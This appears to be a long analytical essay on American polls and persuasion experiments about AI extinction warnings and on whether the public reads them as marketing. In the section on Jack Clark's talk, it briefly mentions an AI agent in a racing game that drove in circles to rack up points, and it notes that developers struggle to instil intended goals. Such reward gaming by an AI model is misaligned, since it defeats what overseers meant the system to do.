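| 26% (largest possible) | 100% | 50% |

In the first row, everyone who calls warnings about AI risk marketing also dismisses the danger. In the last row, they are all worried about it anyway, as Ioan Marc Jones is.

Of the respondents, 63% saw a moderate risk or worse, but only about half called the leaders sincere, so at least 13% of Americans see that much risk without calling the leaders sincere. Some of them may have had no opinion about the leaders. Also, 26% made the marketing charge, while 22% saw a very small risk or none, so at least about 4% of Americans would have made the charge without dismissing the danger, although sampling error could account for a gap that small.

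Public First asked the same people both questions, so comparing perceived risk between those who said "sincere" and those who said "marketing" would settle the matter. Press reports instead give the results by 2024 vote, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of each group chose "almost certain", and the biggest difference was in the share choosing "significant", at 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. This breakdown doesn't help much, because a vote for Trump is a poor stand-in for suspicion of AI executives.

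Public First's sample may also be unrepresentative, and its stated margin of error of 2.2 points covers only random sampling error. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American opinion about AI and leaves out all polls based on opt-in panels, which anyone can join. It cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. If Public First used an opt-in panel, as many online pollsters do, the 17% who said destruction was almost certain may include quite a few people who were joking or clicking at random. Quinnipiac avoids this problem by phoning randomly generated numbers.

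### Distrusting executives is different from doubting AI

About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, while about three quarters of Quinnipiac's had little or no trust in those leaders. If the two pollsters had questioned the same people, at least 24% would have considered the leaders sincere and still distrusted them. This is only a rough guide, because the polls questioned different people about two weeks apart. The two views are compatible, since people can believe that AI leaders mean their warnings and still distrust them for building the technology.

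Some answers that sound like distrust also express concern. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on September 20 and found that 73% worried AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. People who thought AI was too weak to do serious harm would have little reason to give that answer, so it would be a mistake to count most of these respondents as sceptics who ignore warnings.

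Distrust of companies also began well before September. According to Gallup (2026), 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covered every business that uses AI, including banks with chatbots as well as AI developers like Anthropic. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 76% of respondents in a March Quinnipiac poll said companies weren't open enough about how they use AI. People could think this regardless of how powerful they believed AI to be.

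Pollsters have asked less often whether AI is overhyped. *AI Skepticism Outweighs Excitement in the U.S.* (Richter, 2026) reports a survey by the data company Statista in which 28% of Americans said they weren't convinced that AI was as good as people say, and 31% were worried by the speed of its development. Respondents could evidently choose several descriptions of themselves, since the published shares add up to far more than 100%. Anywhere from none to all of the 28% who were unconvinced could therefore also be among the 31% who were worried.

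In another American survey, only 21% thought media coverage exaggerated AI's importance, while 36% thought coverage understated it and another 36% thought coverage was about right. People may be more skeptical of a company's advertisements than of the news, but these results fall well short of showing general weariness with hype.

Even if everyone in Statista's 28% also distrusted AI leaders, they would make up well under half of the 74% who do, so most Americans who distrust the leaders must have some other reason. Comparing separate polls is crude, but the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain.

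Quinnipiac University (2026) also found in March that a slight majority of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who felt the industry had oversold its products would be unlikely to give that answer, although someone could be surprised by the pace of development and still think Altman exaggerates.

Another kind of distrust concerns what AI produces. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) also reports that 76% of respondents to the March poll thought they could trust AI "hardly ever" or "only some of the time", and 80% were very or somewhat concerned about it, so at least 56% held both views. Like the critics Stiefel defended, some of them may fear AI because it makes mistakes. But the trust question doesn't distinguish people who find AI incompetent from people who fear it is manipulating them.

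People who don't use AI worry more about it than heavy users do, the opposite of what we might expect if doubts about AI made people relaxed. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from June and July, found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Some people probably avoid AI because they dislike or fear it, so the survey can't show how using AI affects people's opinions.

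### How the question changes the answer

At least four polls in 2026 asked Americans about human extinction or something close to it. Besides Politico's and Quinnipiac's, there was one of 3,008 registered voters, which The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes, and one that Ipsos conducted for ABC News and The Washington Post. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries the results of the last of these. Depending on the wording and on which answers are counted, anywhere from 27% to 73% of Americans are worried:

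| Poll, 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May 29 to June 3 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 9 to 13 | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico, September 13 to 15 | Destruction of humanity is almost certain or a significant risk | 37% |
| Politico, same question | It is at least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned about a threat to human survival | 38% |
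| Quinnipiac, same question | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The shares giving strong answers are much closer together, between 27% and 38%. The large majorities appear only after adding people who answered "moderate" risk or "somewhat" concerned, which are easy answers to give. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sensibly be somewhat concerned, given the stakes, without considering it likely.

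Reports of the polls tend to blur the differences between being concerned about a risk, thinking it possible and expecting it. Roser writes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, but Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were. Politico's summary, which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes, is that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Someone who sees only a small risk also thinks AI *could* destroy humanity, so 63% is probably too low an estimate of how many people think it possible. It is far too high an estimate of how many expect it.

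The share of people with a favourable view of AI also depends on the question. When Pew asked in June whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned or more excited, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle option. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, where nearly everyone chose a side, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. But Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys he compared, so that finding is much more reliable than any single percentage.

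The answers a poll offers also affect how much support a policy appears to have. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% chose pausing and 31% chose continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if offered one, and so would some of the people who chose to continue or had no opinion.

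### Opinion before and after the September warnings

The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Yet answers to questions that pollsters had asked before hardly changed, as they should have if the calls had persuaded many people or put them off as yet more advertising.

The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. In early June, 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times on October 8, 64% said AI was developing too fast. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society did rise, from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest since the question began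 in March. However, sampling error could easily produce a three-point difference.

General opinion of AI had been steady earlier in the year too. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, in February or March and again in June or July. Across the two full samples, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, which wasn't a statistically significant change. But opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so opinion on a more specific AI question could change within four months.

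This is weak evidence about the September warnings, because none of the repeated questions concerned extinction or takeover. The total can also stay steady while groups move in opposite directions. In YouGov's June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans said "too fast". The pollsters and wording differed, so the gap may have widened less than these figures suggest, but other autumn polls also show a wide gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

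If Republicans did become less worried, they may have been following their president, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Their distrust of the warnings would then come mostly from a party leader, and little from disappointment with chatbots or old promises about AI.

### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Unusually, the report also shows how the two answers overlap. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who gave both answers.

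About 7% of voters who expected extinction ranked AI among their top two issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes both figures approximate, but believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made little difference to how voters ranked it.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Voters may also distrust the warnings, repeating what they have heard about extinction when a pollster raises the subject but privately discounting it because it came from people with something to sell. Or they may feel helpless, like Theusch, who told the AP that AI would evolve and that he couldn't do anything to control it. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations. It also took place before the break-in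 at Hugging Face and the warnings of September, so AI may have moved up the list since.

Asking for only two issues also sets a very high bar, because a voter who names inflation and healthcare can't also name AI, whereas people can be afraid of any number of things. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports on Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, for which NORC interviewed 1,221 adults in April. Of those adults, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and American involvement in a new world war (58%). Harm from AI to the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%.

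In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with many academics, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the statement why they did, and sorted their answers by theme. The most common reason, given in 36% of the answers, was that other problems mattered more, with climate change a frequent example. About 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

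Neither of those reasons is an accusation about anyone's motives. The first resembles the pattern in The Argument's poll, and the second might come from someone who thinks AI is overhyped or from someone who thinks it is powerful but controllable. But people often don't know why they hold an opinion, and may give a respectable reason when asked. Someone who simply disliked hearing a warning from Sam Altman might have written about climate change. The study also took place when far fewer Americans had used AI, and before the companies' systems had broken into anyone's network.

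Nearly all of these polls are American. An older British one, from Rishi Sunak's time as prime minister, suggests that people there also thought first about everyday matters. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that Britons were much more likely to associate AI with effects on jobs and society, which 50% mentioned, than with threats to humanity's survival. Only 7% felt they had a great deal of understanding of what AI was. Britons may no longer answer this way, and people elsewhere may not respond to American executives as Americans do.

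### Trust in companies and support for restrictions

Most people who distrust the leaders of AI companies still want rules for those companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. At least 60% must therefore have held both views, which is at least four in five of those who distrusted the leaders.

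In *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,099 Americans' answers to the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. They used regressions, which estimate how closely two things are related among people who are alike in the other respects measured. People who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing AI down. People who trusted the government more, or who saw greater risks, were more inclined to support them.

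This result is awkward for a company asking for a slowdown, because the people most inclined to believe the company are the least inclined to want one. The proposal can still win support from people who distrust the company's motives. However, the survey asked about trust in AI companies generally, and it was done in 2023, when those companies' warnings of extinction were still fairly new. The regressions also don't show which opinion came first. Distrust may lead people to favour restrictions, but people who already want AI slowed down may also come to distrust the companies speeding it up.

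## What experiments show about sources, motives and messages

Unlike a survey, an experiment could show whether distrust makes people discount a warning. Researchers would give the same warning to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one of them something that casts doubt on the speaker. The groups would otherwise be alike on average, so a large difference in their later answers would probably come from the doubt.

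There appears to be no published randomised study that varies whether people get the same AI warning from a company head, a former employee or an independent scientist. Nor does there seem to be one that tells only some participants about the speaker's profit motive, or reminds only some of them of a failed prediction. Psychologists have studied sources with a stake in what they say for decades, but on other subjects. Several recent experiments test how AI warnings affect readers, but they don't vary who gives the warning.

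### Arguing against one's own interest

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the classic experiment on self-interested sources in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Students read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued for either stronger or weaker courts. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

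The updating rule predicts this. A criminal would ask for weaker courts whether or not they were a good idea, so the reader learns nothing about courts from his request. He would be unlikely to ask for stronger courts unless he had a reason other than self-interest.

It is harder to tell whether an AI company's warnings go against its own interest, because people disagree about what that interest is. Dario Amodei resembles the criminal who asks for stronger courts if fear drives customers away, but the one who asks for weaker courts if fear sells software. A critic could therefore make a warning much less persuasive by convincing people that it is marketing, without disputing any facts about AI.

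Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken refined the idea in their 1978 paper *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. Participants read a political candidate's speech against a company that was polluting a river, after learning about either the candidate's background or his audience. When he seemed to go against his background or his audience, for example by criticising the polluter in front of business people, participants thought him less biased and agreed with him more.

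The experiment separated two biases that a reader might expect in a speaker. A speaker with a reporting bias knows better but says what suits him, while one with a knowledge bias believes what he says but has seen only one side. Critics accuse AI executives of both. A company head who talks of extinction to impress investors has a reporting bias. One who has spent thirteen years among people who fear superintelligence may have a knowledge bias. Jacob Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic, which is good evidence against a reporting bias but doesn't show whether he had come to believe something false.

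### Recognising a tactic

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) presents a theory that has guided much of the later research on advertising. According to the theory, people learn over a lifetime how advertisers and salespeople work, and when they recognise something as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. For example, a shopper enjoying a chat with a friendly assistant learns that the assistant earns a commission and begins to wonder why he is so friendly. Friestad and Wright did not claim that people always reject a message once they see the tactic. The shopper may decide that the commission is fair and buy anyway.

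In April 2026, Sam Altman called a warning from Amodei "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Amodei had repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview. Listeners who learn from Altman's remark to question the motives behind a warning might also question his, since he heads a rival company.

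Two experiments with chatbots test whether such a lesson works. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to talk with ChatGPT, over three rounds, about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot was less persuasive when people had first heard that it was politically biased. It was correcting a mistake, so an attack on a speaker's motives can evidently weaken a good argument as well as a bad one.

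*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments in which people talked to a language model that was trying to change their beliefs. Some participants read a general warning first. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning along with information about the model's specific motives. Researchers studying company warnings could copy the second experiment's design, because two of its groups differ only in whether people learn the motive. However, people in both experiments distrusted a machine they were talking to, and they may react differently to an executive on the news.

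Suspicion of a source may also fade with time. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles attributed to sources they trusted or distrusted. One article, about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students at first discounted the articles from distrusted sources, but their scepticism faded as they separated the content from its source. Later researchers reliably produced this "sleeper effect" only when the message was strong and people lost track of their reason for discounting it. Critics of AI companies repeat the charge that warnings are marketing at almost every announcement, which may keep people from forgetting that reason.

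How much the speaker matters also depends on how hard the listener is thinking. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likeability made no difference. Likeability did affect the opinions of those who expected to discuss a different topic.

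Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so many of them may judge a warning by who gives it. The hospital administrator has every reason to study the arguments, though for a company's own test results she still has to judge the source. (Likeability isn't the same as honesty either, and a careful reader has more reason to care about the second.)

### Scientists, journalists and warning labels

The experiment that comes closest to testing how the messenger affects views of AI is about AI's environmental impact. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a news outlet that described AI as either good or bad for the environment. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The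 group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved ratings from that average.

| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Replacing the positive text with the negative one moved opinion by about 50 points, while replacing the scientist with a news outlet moved it by at most about 2. Of the many outcomes the researchers measured, the messenger significantly affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons, that result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on home heating, in which varying the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness had equally little effect.

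In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne found a similar pattern for labels that mark claims on social media as false. In an experiment with 2,049 people, labels from the platform, other users, fact checkers and an AI system all lowered trust in false information, and the AI's labels worked slightly better than the rest.

These results suggest that people pay more attention to the message than to the messenger, but none of the messengers had much to gain. Neither a scientist nor a reporter obviously profits when people think AI uses too much electricity. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the journalist was also reporting on scientists' findings, so readers who trusted scientists could trust both versions. By contrast, the source mattered a great deal in the 1966 experiment, in which one messenger was a criminal.

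*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment with a more relevant set of speakers, in which 111 AI experts each read one of four passages. Stuart Russell, a professor who wrote a leading AI textbook, wrote one, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote another. The third was a warning by Bill Joy, a computer scientist and company founder, about other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. The passages made different arguments, so a difference between Russell's readers and Aschenbrenner's might come from the author, the argument or the style.

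### What frightening texts change

Hoes and Gilardi ran the largest experiments on AI warnings to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they recruited 10,800 people for three studies between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 from Britain. In each study, one group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

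The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the effect was 0.31 points, but this result was less certain statistically.

If the headlines also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table gives all seven estimates that Hoes and Gilardi report. The last column gives p-values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested. A p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

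| What people rated about present harms | Study and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
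| How serious their impact would be | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious their impact would be | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Concern about present harms rose in six of the seven estimates, including the only clearly significant one. It fell in one estimate, in the second study, but that fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in the third study. So there is no good evidence that reading about extinction made people care less about present harms.

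This is strong evidence about readers, but Kayser-Bril's version of the charge was about politicians. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but parliaments have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited space. Warnings about extinction could take up that time and space even if no reader became less worried about discrimination. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

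The experiments also don't show whether readers suspected the source. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, and Hoes and Gilardi did not vary who gave the warning.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that measured a wider range of opinions. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. Critics often blame such language for hype. The researchers compared 718 people who read human-sounding or plainer versions of the same articles, and found little or no difference in opinion. The language therefore had little immediate effect, though years of reading it might have a larger one.

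Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic AI risk, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report the evidence for these changes as Bayes factors, which measure how much better the answers fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the first change, which is overwhelming evidence, and about 37 for the second. The evidence on whether their fear of losing control over AI changed was inconclusive.

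The 147,000 figure is more trustworthy than the 37 because the question about society was the same before and after reading, while the researchers used different questions about safety testing each time, always in the same order. If the second set tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody's opinion had changed. Participants could also guess how an article about catastrophe was meant to affect them.

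### Whether danger sells

The nearest classic test of whether danger attracts people is Brad Bushman and Angela Stack's *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), which reports that labels warning of violence made students more interested in watching violent television programmes. Labels that only described the content did not have this effect. Perhaps people resent being told what not to watch.

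This gives limited support to the idea that a warning can advertise a product. Someone who chooses a violent film may want the violence, which can't hurt them, but few people buy software because they want the catastrophe that AI warnings describe. If warnings of danger help sell AI, they must do so indirectly, by making the product seem powerful and therefore more useful.

Experiments have tested parts of that chain. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. But Hou and colleagues also asked whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it would replace experts and human company. The combined answers barely changed after people read articles about catastrophe, and were about seven times more likely if the articles had no effect than if they had one. These readers thought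 worse of AI's effect on society, but apparently didn't think it any more able to do human work.

In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the text on AI's environmental harm lowered people's intention to use AI by 9.3 points but had no clear effect on their willingness to pay for a premium chatbot subscription. The positive text raised that willingness by 8 points. Consumers, at least, seem to respond to good news about AI much as they do to good news about other products.

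These results count against the simplest version of the marketing charge, that warnings make the public want AI. They don't settle the stronger version, because a warning about high electricity use doesn't make a chatbot seem clever, and none of the experiments recruited investors or corporate buyers.

### A contest between messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants answered 15 questions each. Every question showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least.

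Of the six themes, jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method gives clear rankings because it forces people to choose, but it can't show whether any message persuaded anyone. Someone who found all 18 messages alarming, or all 18 silly, would still have to rate some as more compelling than others. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines could therefore raise fear of extinction even though similar messages finished last in this test. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. Trippenbach and colleagues found that one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

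They attribute the result partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. Suspicion of AI companies could also produce the same ranking. A worker can judge for herself whether her employer might replace her, but most of what she has heard about extinction probably came from experts and executives. The test did not measure fear of death or trust in the source.

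Trippenbach and his colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, and their paper argues for public mobilisation. By the logic of the 1966 experiment, this makes their result a little more believable, because they take existential risk seriously and would presumably have been glad to find that it moved people.

### One evening at Harvard

People who hear the whole case for AI risk may react differently from people who see a headline. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. The audience answered a version of AI Impacts' extinction question that asked them to assume nobody would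 do much to restrain AI companies.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of them gave the same answer both times. 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it, and the mean rose by only 6 points, to 56.9%.

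The median jumped because of the survey's design. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers recorded the 40–60% range as 50% and the 60–80% range as 70%. The median is the middle person's answer, so if that person moves up one range, the median rises by 20 points, however few others have moved.

People who were new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. The newcomers may have raised their estimates because Soares taught them something, or because they had weaker opinions and were more willing to please a speaker they had just met.

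There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour on some other subject. The audience had chosen to come, and some people who were unimpressed may have left without answering the second survey. The study also provides little evidence about suspicion of motives, because everyone heard the same speaker, Soares, who doesn't sell AI but did have a book to promote. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves, and they acknowledge most of these limits.

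### The missing experiment

An experiment on the central question would independently vary the speaker and a hype cue, meaning a sentence that suggests the warning is exaggeration or advertising. The warning would have to stay the same, or the researchers would repeat the problem with the four passages for experts.

Researchers could do this without deceiving anyone, because Altman, Hinton and Bengio all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They could attribute it to the head of an AI company for one group, to a scientist who had just left Google for another, and to a university professor for a third. Half of each group would also read a cue, such as a note that some people think AI companies warn of danger to make their products seem powerful. This would make six groups, and a seventh would read no warning.

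The statement contains no claim about what AI can do, so this version would test suspicion of motives but not doubts about evidence. A second version could test those doubts with a warning about hacking that quotes a company's own results. A third could test the effect of remembering earlier alarms by replacing the marketing cue with a reminder of GPT-2.

The "professor" may not be a neutral choice of speaker. Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys between 2023 and 2025 found that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. Researchers should therefore ask participants how much they trust each speaker rather than assume that an academic title removes suspicion.

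Participants would then answer separate questions about sincerity, danger, priority and policy, the four judgments that people call "concern", because the cue might change only some of them.

The group that reads no warning provides a baseline for measuring the discount. If people who read the warning and the cue give the same risk estimate as this group, the cue has cancelled the warning. If their estimate is lower, they are treating the warning as evidence of safety, which the updating rule seldom justifies. The researchers should also ask beforehand how capable people think AI is. If the cue reassured those who think AI is weak and angered those who think it is strong, the average estimate might not change.

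Such an experiment needs a lot of people. The number required in each of two groups is roughly

7.85 × 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the share of people who give some answer, such as seeing a serious risk, and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a share near 50% and a difference of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 7.85 × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or 1,570 people per group.

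How many people the whole study needs depends on what it is trying to find out:

| Question, for a 5-point difference | People per group | Total in six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cue matter on average, across all three speakers? | about 523 | 3,140 |
| Does the cue matter for the company head? | 1,570 | 9,420 |
| Does the cue matter *more* for the company head than for the professor? | 3,140 | 18,840 |

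The first row needs relatively few participants because it uses data from all three speakers' groups. The last row needs more because it compares two differences, each with its own sampling error, but it is the one that tests whether hype damages company warnings in particular. If the cue hurt the professor's warning just as much, the companies' reputation would be damaging independent experts' warnings too.

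Adding a seventh group of the same size to the second row brings the total to 10,990 people, close to the 10,800 that Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The experiment is therefore feasible unless the true effect is small. Detecting a 2-point difference would take over 9,800 people per group. A study with a few hundred per group could easily miss an effect large enough to matter in an election.

About a quarter of Americans already call the leaders' warnings marketing, so even in a large study they would learn nothing new from the cue. The researchers should question everyone else again after a month, because by then Hovland and Weiss's students had begun to forget whom they distrusted.

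## How politicians respond to warnings they suspect

Politicians who distrust the AI companies have responded to their warnings in opposite ways. Some think that if the warnings are self-serving, the rules the companies want must be too, and they reject both. Others think that companies they can't trust shouldn't be in charge of a dangerous technology, and they want the government to take control of it.

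### Sacks, Clark and "fear-mongering"

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but when we turn on the light, Clark said, we find real creatures, today's AI systems. He was "deeply afraid" of them. He said that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of knowing what it was, that AI tools had begun to write some of the code for their successors, and that developers still had trouble giving a system the goal they intended. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei had written about a boat in a racing game that learned to drive in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because it scored more points that way than by finishing the race.

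A suspicious reader could find plenty to object to. Clark called the new model "excellent at coding" in the middle of his warning, and observed that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". But his requests were fairly mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data about jobs, mental health and child safety, and publish details about systems that pursue the wrong goals.

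David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt startups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. But Clark had made a similar accusation in his talk, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool.

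Nobody can check directly whether Anthropic was really afraid, so the laws it supported are useful evidence. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), published a week after Sacks's post, Amodei pointed to SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. A company trying to burden startups with paperwork wouldn't normally propose exempting them. Amodei also noted that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a margin that one company's lobbying can hardly explain.

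Amodei's reply leaves some room for suspicion. Anthropic was already publishing safety protocols, so the law required little new work from it and might require more from a large but less careful rival. He added that hurting startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. That is true of startups that build products on Claude, but those that train their own models are competitors.

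Sacks also had a reason to oppose state laws even if he thought Amodei was sincere. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports his argument that a "patchwork" of state rules could make the United States lose its race with China. According to Nolan, another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, extended the suspicion to people who don't sell AI, complaining of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using California to make law for the whole country.

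### Trump and Vance

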